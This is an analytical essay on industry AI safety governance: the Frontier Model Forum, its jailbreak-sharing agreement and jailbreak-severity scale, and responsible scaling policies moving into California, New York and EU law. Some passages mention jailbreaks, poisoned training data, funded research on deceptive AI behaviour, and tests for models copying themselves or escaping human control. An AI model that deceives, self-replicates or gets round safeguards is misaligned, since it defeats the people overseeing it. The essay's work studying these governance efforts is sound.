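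The visitor showed them how much grease to put on the thread that held the crystal, sometimes by running the thread across the bridge of his nose. Above all, they learned patience from him, because he would adjust the apparatus slightly and try again for days before he accepted a disappointing result. Testing an AI model probably calls for similar judgement, such as how long to keep trying before concluding that the model can't do something dangerous.

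The Glasgow physicists believed the Russian result long before they could reproduce it, because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked. They kept believing it even after three weeks of failure with a crystal that turned out to be worse than the Russians had said. This trust kept them going until they succeeded, but it would have wasted even more of their time if the result had been wrong.

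Rivals exchange this kind of knowledge too. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at ten American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. All ten firms traded secret know-how, sometimes with direct competitors, and some even trained competitors' workers for free. He added an eleventh firm because others had named it as an exception, and it did not trade know-how.

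Von Hippel's explanation is that most know-how is useful but not decisive. Suppose two firms each have one piece. Each piece is worth v to a firm even if its rival has it too, and an extra e if the rival does not. A firm that keeps its secret has v + e. If they swap, each has 2v, so both gain by swapping when v is greater than e. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally traded know-how freely, stopped when competing for an important government contract, and started again afterwards.

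By this reasoning, AI companies should share news of a jailbreak more readily than a training method that gives them a commercial lead. The Forum's members formalized some of this sharing in a 2025 agreement. But companies that share information want something in return. One steel firm told von Hippel that it barred other firms from its plant if they barred it from theirs. A university department or consumer group without a frontier model has little to trade, so it may never hear what the companies' staff tell one another.

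### How many independent opinions does a group have?

If thirty experts agree, it matters whether they reached their views separately. Suppose that n experts each estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have variance s², and that the errors of any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average estimate combines n variances with n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², and divides the total by n²:

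s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

The average of m fully independent experts would have variance s²/m. The two are equal when

m = n/[1 + (n − 1)r].

Thirty experts whose opinions have an illustrative correlation of r = 0.3 are worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.3), or about three, independent experts. Inviting more people of the same kind hardly helps. Three hundred would be worth about 3.3 independent experts, and the maximum for a group of any size is 1/r, which is also about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low".

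Expert panels vary widely in how much their members' errors move together. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) studied 28 panels that had answered some questions with known answers, and recorded whether each expert had guessed too high or too low on each question. They could rule out independence in about half the panels, which they thought was fewer than many people would have expected. The other panels had often answered fewer questions, so the test may have missed some dependence.

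Their main example is a panel of eight experts on how radioactive material disperses after a nuclear accident. All eight guessed too low on 8 of 23 questions. Given how often each expert guessed low, this would be expected on fewer than one question if their errors were independent. The average correlation between experts in the direction of their errors was about 0.55, which would make the eight equivalent to fewer than two independent experts. This estimate is rough because it ignores the size of the errors. Among five property investment managers, the average correlation was 0.32.

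Nobody has measured r for the people who founded AI safety bodies, and doing so would be hard because many of their most important judgements concern disasters that have not happened. The figure of 0.3 only illustrates how much a moderate correlation can matter.

### Contacts beyond the group

Close friends are also poor sources of news. In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that if one person is close to two others, those two will probably meet. Strong friendships therefore form closed circles, and the links between circles are mostly weak. Granovetter surveyed people near Boston who had found a new job through a contact, and asked how often they had seen that contact at the time. Only 17% had seen the contact at least twice a week, while 28% had seen the contact once a year or less.

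A much larger test supports a modified version of the argument. In *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties*, Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) analysed experiments in which LinkedIn varied the new contacts it suggested to some 20 million users. Moderately weak ties led to more job changes than either strong ties or the very weakest ones. An AI company may therefore learn more from a hospital safety officer whom its staff meet a few times a year than from another former colleague or a stranger who once signed an open letter.

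For *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), Ronald Burt asked managers at a large American electronics company how to improve its supply chain, and had two senior managers judge their suggestions. Brokers, Burt's term for people who connect separate groups, were more likely to have ideas that the judges valued. Burt could not rule out that people with good ideas attract more varied contacts.

Many of the people Christiano connects already share a vocabulary and a view of the main risks, even though he looks like a broker in the table of careers above. By Burt's argument, a better broker would connect them to people who think differently, such as aviation regulators or trade unionists.

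### Shared knowledge or shared error?

The formula concerns the correlation between experts' errors, which can be low even when their answers are nearly identical. Two people who both say that seven times eight is 56 agree perfectly, and there is no need for a third opinion. Many people around OpenAI, ARC and Anthropic worry about similar risks, possibly because they have seen the same test results. In that case, their agreement reflects real knowledge.

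Experts whose errors move together are not necessarily inaccurate. Kallen and Cooke found no significant relation between how closely a panel's errors moved together and how well calibrated the experts were, meaning how well their stated uncertainty matched the facts. The main danger is overconfidence in the group's combined view. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article on consensus among experts, the spread of similar experts' predictions "may considerably understate uncertainty".

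The best way to tell knowledge from error is to check the group's judgements against something its members don't control. When a company claims that its model refuses dangerous requests, hackers can test the claim within hours. The group will probably discover a mistake of this kind, so its shared background does little harm. A threshold for biological risk gets almost no such feedback, so a shared mistake could last for years. Feedback also can't settle how much risk the public should accept, because that depends on values as well as facts.

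### Do outsiders help?

Outsiders may well slow a group down without correcting it. They lack the insiders' tacit knowledge, so insiders must spend time explaining things to them. They may also be less accurate. An outsider whose typical error is twice as large as an insider's adds only a quarter as much information, even if that error is independent. On average, mixed teams aren't clearly better. Horwitz and Horwitz (2007) pooled earlier research in *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* and found that teams with varied expertise did somewhat better, but that demographic variety made little difference.

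Outsiders appear more useful in experiments on particular tasks. Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009), in *Is the Pain Worth the Gain?*, gave a murder mystery to groups of three students from the same fraternity or sorority, and added a fourth student five minutes into the discussion. The share of groups that named the right suspect was 60% when the newcomer came from a different house, compared with 29% when the newcomer came from the same one. The outsiders' presence seems to have made the original members examine the evidence more carefully, and the improvement did not come from new ideas the outsiders brought. However, the mixed groups felt less confident and thought they had worked together less well.

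In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), Samuel Sommers found a similar pattern among mock juries. Racially mixed juries deliberated longer than all-white juries (about 50 minutes compared with 38) and made fewer factual errors (about four compared with seven). But students and mock jurors need no special training for these tasks, so the results may not apply to designing a virology test.

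The benefit of adding outsiders also depends on how much weight the group gives their estimates. Suppose three outsiders join the thirty experts whose errors correlate at 0.3, and the outsiders are equally accurate but have errors independent of everyone else's. If the group weights each estimate optimally, the thirty-three are worth about six independent experts, twice as many as before. If it takes a simple average, they are worth only 3.7.

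## What has the Frontier Model Forum achieved?

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum intended from the start to bring in outsiders. In a joint statement on Google's site in July 2023, the four companies promised that over the coming months they would set up an advisory board "representing a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". They repeated the promise that October when they hired Chris Meserole from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as executive director, according to VOI's *Artificial Intelligence Security Forum Launches First Director, Chris Meserole*.

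There is no public sign that the Frontier Model Forum's advisory board was ever appointed. The Forum's account of its governance mentions Meserole and an operating board from the member companies, but no advisers. Its *Publications*, a dated list of briefs, comments and news, includes no announcement of an advisory board either. The Forum does consult outside experts on technical questions, for example through its biology working group, but an advisory board could also have asked whether the Forum was working on the right things.

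The companies dropped one of their four original aims, which was to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. They still aim to identify good safety practices, support research, and help people share information about risks.

### Members, money and control

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum on 20 May 2024. To join, a company must now have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, a record of safety work (shown by documentation, review procedures and research), and a clear intention to contribute to the Forum. The first requirement is a little looser than in 2023, when members had to both develop and deploy such models.

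The Forum doesn't say publicly who decides whether a company's safety record is good enough for membership. Presumably the board does, and its members work for the applicant's competitors. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI applied and was rejected or never wanted to join.

The Frontier Model Forum's annual report for 2024–25 lists these board members:

| Company | Board member | Post |
|---|---|---|
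| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

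People in such posts can probably commit their employers to a joint position more easily than a laboratory scientist could. Many of them also manage their employers' relations with governments, which may give them a reason to prefer documents that every member already finds acceptable.

The Forum, the industry's main safety coalition, had operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Members' fees fund it, so an equal split would have cost each of the six members about $500,000 in 2025. Eight companies together paid $2.8 million, nearly as much as the Forum's 2025 revenue, for influence over the organization that now hosts the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

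The Forum spent 55% of its money on programmes in the first year and 61% in the second, and most of the rest on administration. The annual report doesn't give the number of staff, but a budget of this size can't pay for many. The Forum relies on specialists from its member companies for much of the drafting.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum has also helped to pay for research. The AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023, received $12 million from the four founding companies, three philanthropic organisations (Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations) and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological safety tests, other dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. A second round in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients and added subjects such as cybersecurity and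 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the research group SecureBio developed. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons to test whether models give dangerous help. When the annual report came out, the company was still waiting for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. Both products are useful, and they fit the theory that a few large firms will pay for tests that everyone can use. However, Tallinn, at least, was already paying for safety research, so some of the money might have reached similar projects without the Forum.

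The companies also have more control over the fund than they did at first. A separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, chose and supervised the early grants. It announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum, whose board consists of AI companies, now manages grants for tests that may embarrass those companies. There is no evidence that it has turned down a project for that reason, but a separate grant committee would make that suspicion easier to dismiss.

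### How the companies share information

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to tell one another about dangers specific to frontier AI. Forum staff had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before the agreement, the Forum had mostly arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about findings that a member was publishing anyway, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks.

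Suppose that an engineer at one of the companies finds a prompt that makes several firms' models write malicious software. The company first checks that the finding belongs to one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that weaken a model's safeguards or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who is behind them.
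- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

The malicious prompt is a vulnerability, so the company may share it, but the agreement does not require it to. The Forum provides a confidential channel for sharing it with other members. Recipients may use the information only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), all of which concern safety or security. A recipient could test its own model with the prompt, strengthen its filters, or create training examples that teach the model to refuse. The list does not cover using the information to make a product more attractive to customers.

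The public learns almost nothing about particular exchanges. The Forum has described the agreement without publishing its full text, and hasn't said how much each company has contributed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that these had supported efforts to make models safer. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. Even a yearly count of warnings and the repairs that followed would help, and it would reveal very little to attackers.

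The founders wanted channels that included governments and other interested parties. For now only member firms take part, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring what it could share with governments. Members can also brief officials directly. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a US House subcommittee that many developers already had voluntary arrangements to do so. He asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows competitors to tell one another.

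The Forum argues that sharing a warning should not automatically create a duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would share less if doing so could lead to a penalty. Engineers at other companies may need to know about a near miss, but a company that feared an investigation could keep quiet about it. Regulators may need to know about near misses too, and under the present arrangement six companies could know about a serious weakness without the government knowing. Separate legal duties to report serious incidents would reduce this problem, and the Forum accepts that such duties can be appropriate if the law defines the incidents precisely.

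OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", which is training a model on a stronger model's answers in breach of its owner's terms of service, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Meserole argues that this is a safety problem because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, which makes it attractive to criminals once someone releases it openly. But the companies would have a commercial reason to stop cheap copies of their products even if the copies were perfectly safe, so their cooperation here is weak evidence that they would share a warning that only cost them money.

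### What the technical reports settle

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published five technical reports and 18 shorter issue briefs. In a letter in the annual report, Meserole credits it with a "key role in pioneering" frontier safety frameworks. That seems generous, because Anthropic, OpenAI and METR published or helped define the first frameworks in late 2023, and the Forum didn't publish its first brief on the subject until November 2024. Its larger contribution has been to give the companies a common vocabulary.

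The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two thresholds that companies had given various names. A model crosses the first, an "enabling capability threshold", when it could help someone cause extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. The company must then use the second threshold to decide whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or continue training it. For example, a model with expert knowledge of biology might cross the first threshold but still be released if its filters work well enough to meet the second.

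Members also broadly agree on which dangers to consider. Each company's framework covers at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

The companies disagree about what they should compare a new model's risk with. One choice is a fixed date, so that a model must be acceptable by the standards of, say, 2023. The other is marginal risk, meaning whatever the model adds to the dangers that already exist. In mid-2025 the six companies took these positions, according to the Forum:

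| Company | How it treats existing risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Starts from a fixed 2023 baseline, but may reconsider its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable system without comparable protection |
| Google | May make its own measures depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
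| Meta | Asks whether a model makes possible an outcome that existing tools do not |
| Amazon | Asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools |

The choice of baseline affects which models pass. Suppose every company accepts a model if it raises the chance of some disaster by less than 5% over the level existing models allow. If ten models in a row each raise the chance by 4%, all ten pass, but the chance ends up about 1.48 times its original level (1.04¹⁰). With the same 5% limit and a fixed baseline, the second model would fail, because 1.04² is about 1.08. The Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep".

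A fixed baseline also has a drawback. If a careless company has already released something dangerous, a careful one may lose customers by holding back a model that adds hardly any further risk. Anthropic and OpenAI promise that if they adjust their safeguards in response to a rival, they will remain more cautious than that rival, and OpenAI also commits to announcing the adjustment. A rival's behaviour can still weaken the promises of at least three members.

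An industry coalition could be very useful here, since its members could agree on a shared baseline and limit. The Forum writes that the question "would benefit from harmonized practices", but it leaves the choice to each company. It also declines to say how much risk is acceptable, because it thinks that requires public discussion and democratic decisions. This is right in principle, but for now the Forum invites readers of its report to email feedback, and each company keeps setting its own limit until someone organises the discussion.

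Other Frontier Model Forum reports leave similar room for judgement. The one on outside assessments describes how members use such assessments "where appropriate". *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards that members use or are still researching, and the known limits of these safeguards. This candour makes the reports a good introduction for a company writing its first framework, but also makes them hard to enforce.

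### Do the members follow them?

Members would find it difficult to go against most of these reports, because the reports mainly describe what members already do. The report on testing for dangerous capabilities offers what the Frontier Model Forum calls a "field-wide perspective" rather than an account of any one company's methods. Each of the six members has published a framework that covers advanced cyber threats. This shows that the companies agree on the broad outline, but they might have done so without the Forum.

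Evidence on whether companies follow the Forum's detailed reporting advice is indirect. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the safety documentation for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard from outside the Forum. Each company's report had useful details that the other two lacked. The Forum had published its own advice on reporting biological tests in March 2025, only a month or two before these reports, so the companies had little time to act on it. The advice also lets them share some results only with trusted experts or keep them private, so a missing detail doesn't prove that a company ignored it.

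The companies' safeguards also vary widely in strength. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers broke the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each, while those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held. Forum membership evidently doesn't guarantee strong safeguards, although the result can't show whether Google's would have been weaker outside the Forum.

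### Influence without penalties

The Forum has announced no penalty for a member that abandons its framework or withholds an important warning. It treats voluntary participation as a strength, because people share sensitive information only when they trust one another. This reasoning works for sharing information about jailbreaks but is much less convincing for a decision to delay a profitable model. Stan reported a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a separate standards authority, which suggests that even some members want more than the Forum provides.

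Critics worried about political influence from the first day. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, quoted Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying. Fagan said any organisation's attempt to influence policy can count as lobbying. He expected lawmakers to depend on the companies' knowledge because regulators "will always be behind", but he held lawmakers responsible for preventing undue influence.

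The Forum answers that it has a policy against lobbying. Meserole opened his testimony in June 2026 by promising not to advocate particular measures. He then recommended that policymakers build on existing information channels instead of creating new ones. His advice was modest and probably sound, but it was an industry body's advice on how the government should deal with that industry. The Forum had also responded to five requests for comment from US agencies by then.

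The Frontier Model Forum says it works partly in private because publications on cyberattacks can help attackers. Experts therefore review such material before it is published, according to the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*. That is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but it doesn't explain why the Forum keeps quiet about how it admits members or what happened to the advisory board.

### A more open process in 2026

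In 2026 the Forum still had six members, and Meserole still ran it. It added nuclear risks to its four existing areas of work: biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. It also published briefs on subjects such as the security of AI agents and whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning.

The Forum's scale for rating cyber jailbreaks is the most practical of these products. An assessor scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The scores combine into a tier, so companies can fix the worst problems first. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to score ordinary software flaws.

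The scale can also be tested, unlike most of the Frontier Model Forum's guidance. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether higher ratings correspond to greater danger. Its public comment period is a clearer invitation than an email address at the end of a report, but the Forum will consult its members on which comments to accept and hasn't promised to publish them. Five of the six companies supplied statements supporting the launch. Meta did not, and neither it nor the Forum has explained why.

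The Forum is also supporting work it doesn't control. In June 2026 an American standards committee, INCITS, invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to help write a standard for managing frontier AI risks. Meserole endorsed the project in ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). If outsiders take part, they will have a formal say in questions the Forum's members have so far discussed mainly among themselves.

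### MLCommons and the Coalition for Secure AI

Two other coalitions that include large AI companies have chosen broader membership. MLCommons, which began in 2020 and is best known for measuring how fast computers run AI models, has more than a hundred members, including chipmakers and universities. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons makes some of the prompts public and hides others so that developers can't train on them. It also publishes grades for named models, whereas the Forum pays for tests but doesn't grade its members.

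The Coalition for Secure AI started in July 2024 under OASIS Open, an established standards organisation. Its founding sponsors included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Nvidia and IBM. Sponsors pay fees and hold the seats on its governing board, but outsiders can contribute to its technical work, much of which is done publicly on the software site GitHub. The coalition produces guidance on topics such as securing the components of an AI system and responding to attacks.

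Neither group concentrates on catastrophic risks as the Forum does, and a public working group would be unsuitable for discussing how to make a virus more dangerous. But five of the Forum's six members have already accepted a more open process elsewhere, so they could probably accept one for the Forum's work that contains no dangerous details.

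## How did one group's draft spread through the industry and into law?

ARC Evals, the testing project inside Paul Christiano's non-profit, had no power over any AI company when it proposed the frontier safety framework in September 2023. It called the framework a "responsible scaling policy", where "scaling" means making AI systems more capable through more computing power or better methods. In January 2026 a California law began requiring the largest developers to publish such a policy and follow it.

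The proposal, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Anthropic had already adopted the idea in a policy that took effect on 19 September, a week before the proposal came out. Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing.

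These people had close ties, even for this field. Christiano was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company had to consult before changing the policy. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

### From threshold to pause

ARC Evals wanted each developer to settle its thresholds, tests and safeguards in advance, and to say what it would do if the safeguards weren't ready. It also wanted outsiders to be able to check whether the developer was keeping these commitments. ARC Evals hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found something dangerous.

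Anthropic turned the idea into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, then its current model, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

To test for self-copying, Anthropic planned to set tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would set off the alarm. Anthropic deliberately made the test sensitive, so that a model with only a one-in-ten chance of success on each try would still pass a task about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

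A model can also become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic therefore promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. It aimed to set the alarm at one-sixth of the level where it expected danger to begin. Suppose danger begins at 6 units. A model tested just below 1 unit wouldn't set off the alarm, but its next test would come just below 4 units, still a third below the danger level.

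If the alarm went off and the level 3 safeguards weren't in place, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic could resume after writing a better one. Otherwise it would have to wait for the safeguards, which included security strong enough to protect the model from most thieves. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock it down and senior executives would consider deleting it.

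According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the fixed sixfold margin in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support an exact number. It also extended the maximum time between full evaluations from three months to six because it found that the shorter interval left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

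### How other companies came to adopt it

In a 1983 article, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that lead organisations in the same field to become more alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends, and can be a law or just a firm request. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from professionals who share training and contacts and carry ideas from job to job.

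Anthropic's adoption is a clear case of normative pressure. In its announcement, the company credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that "inspired our approach".

Governments also took up the idea early. ARC Evals' post links to statements on responsible scaling by Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, and by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote the Californian law. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and recommended what it called "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic welcomed this in its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and said it wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. Christiano sat on the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce at the time, so he may have helped bring the idea to ministers. That is a guess based on his position,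 and ministers had other advisers.

OpenAI published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and based it on scientific judgements of "when and how it is safe to proceed". Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) says that its own policy encouraged both companies to adopt similar ones. The order of events fits imitation, but the British government had also been asking for such policies, and the dates are not enough to separate the two influences.

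OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 acknowledges that the company's approach draws on the proposal "first introduced by METR" and on industry best practices. It doesn't mention Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. The evidence for direct influence on Google DeepMind is mainly Anthropic's own account and the resemblance between the documents.

Most of the other companies responded to a government request. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks by February 2025. Four more joined later. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published policies, from the six members of the Frontier Model Forum and from Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Eight of the twenty signatories therefore still had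 not published one, a poor result given that the promise only required them to publish a document.

METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for the model's parameters and conditions for halting development. All twelve described safeguards for released models, nine set out when the company would stop a release, and eight set out when it would stop development. Adding up METR's results by company shows that the policies of the Forum's members included 8.8 of the nine elements on average, while those of the other six companies included 6.0. The policy of G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had all nine, and Cohere's had four.

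Regular contact through the Forum may explain some of this gap. But Forum members are also mostly larger companies with more safety staff, and the Forum admits only companies that already have a record of safety work.

A policy can contain an element and still handle it badly. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved a good deal just by copying one another. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept.

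### From promise to legal duty

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, after independent experts led the drafting. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. A company that signs must write a framework with measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't yet reached. It must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. It must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead.

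Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe the Code as a voluntary guide to duties that the EU's AI Act makes compulsory, so a company may refuse to sign and show in some other way that it complies. Meta refused, although it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, while xAI, which doesn't, signed the safety chapter. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. (The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028.)

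California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation.

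New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Its final version follows SB 53 closely and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. In June 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) listed all three among "recent and pending state laws".

Anthropic says that the principles behind its policy and similar ones "helped to inform" these laws. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* goes further and says that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this claim, and GovAI, which Jade Leung helped to found, belongs to the same circle. The claim is still very plausible, because Wiener was using ARC Evals' vocabulary two years before SB 53 passed, and the law requires the same kind of document that the companies had been publishing.

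Wording from company policies also appears in the documents that companies write to comply with the law. OpenAI's May 2026 framework describes a model that, compared with the tools available in 2021, gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's voluntary policy had used almost identical words for its "High" threshold a year earlier.

### What changed on the way

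In 2023 Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's framework for complying with the new laws uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Anthropic's voluntary policy now focuses on larger harms, such as threats to human existence, and the company deals with legal definitions in a separate document.

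The law also restored attention to a risk that OpenAI had played down. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. According to Fortune (2025), that revision made mandatory testing for disinformation voluntary. The EU's Code requires companies to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's 2026 framework covers it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and expects to rely more on monitoring than on tests before release.

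The commitment to pause changed the most.

| Source of the rule | What happens if safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|
| METR, September 2023 | The developer pauses. It may continue if rivals' progress is too dangerous, but must say openly that its own work is no longer safe. |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic pauses training or delays release. It may loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments. |
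| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | In the extreme case, the company does not develop or release the model. |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI holds back a "High" model and requires safeguards even during the development of a "Critical" one. It may adjust these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. |
| EU Code, July 2025 | The company goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. |
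| SB 53, in force January 2026 | The company must follow its own framework. The law itself requires no pause. |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them. |

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

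Anthropic abandoned the unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It gave three reasons: tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The highest security level on a RAND Corporation scale, for example, would probably require help from national security agencies.

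In biology, for example, the thresholds became blurred. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

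The new promise makes some sense, since in a repeated prisoner's dilemma only conditional cooperation gives a rival a reason to cooperate. But Anthropic promises a delay only if it has clear evidence that nobody is close behind, or strong evidence that every close rival is being careful, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. If the race is close and one rival is careless, Anthropic promises no delay, although it says it would "strongly consider" one. A pause would hurt the company most in that situation, which may well be the most likely one.

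ARC Evals had foreseen this problem. Its 2023 proposal let a company continue in a dangerous race, but only after the company had exhausted other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company then had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's current policy instead requires regular public reports on risk, which should explain any gap between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. These reports give the public more routine information than the original proposal did, but a weaker warning when a company's work is no longer safe.

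*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. The policy had always allowed revisions, and Anthropic followed the procedure for making them. But the original promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became difficult. Anthropic changed the promise before reaching the higher levels, where it expected the safeguards to be hardest to provide.

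The laws do little to replace the lost promise. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company decide how strict to make it. New York's legislature originally passed a RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor. The EU's Code comes closest to requiring a company to stop, though the company makes the first judgement about what risk is acceptable.

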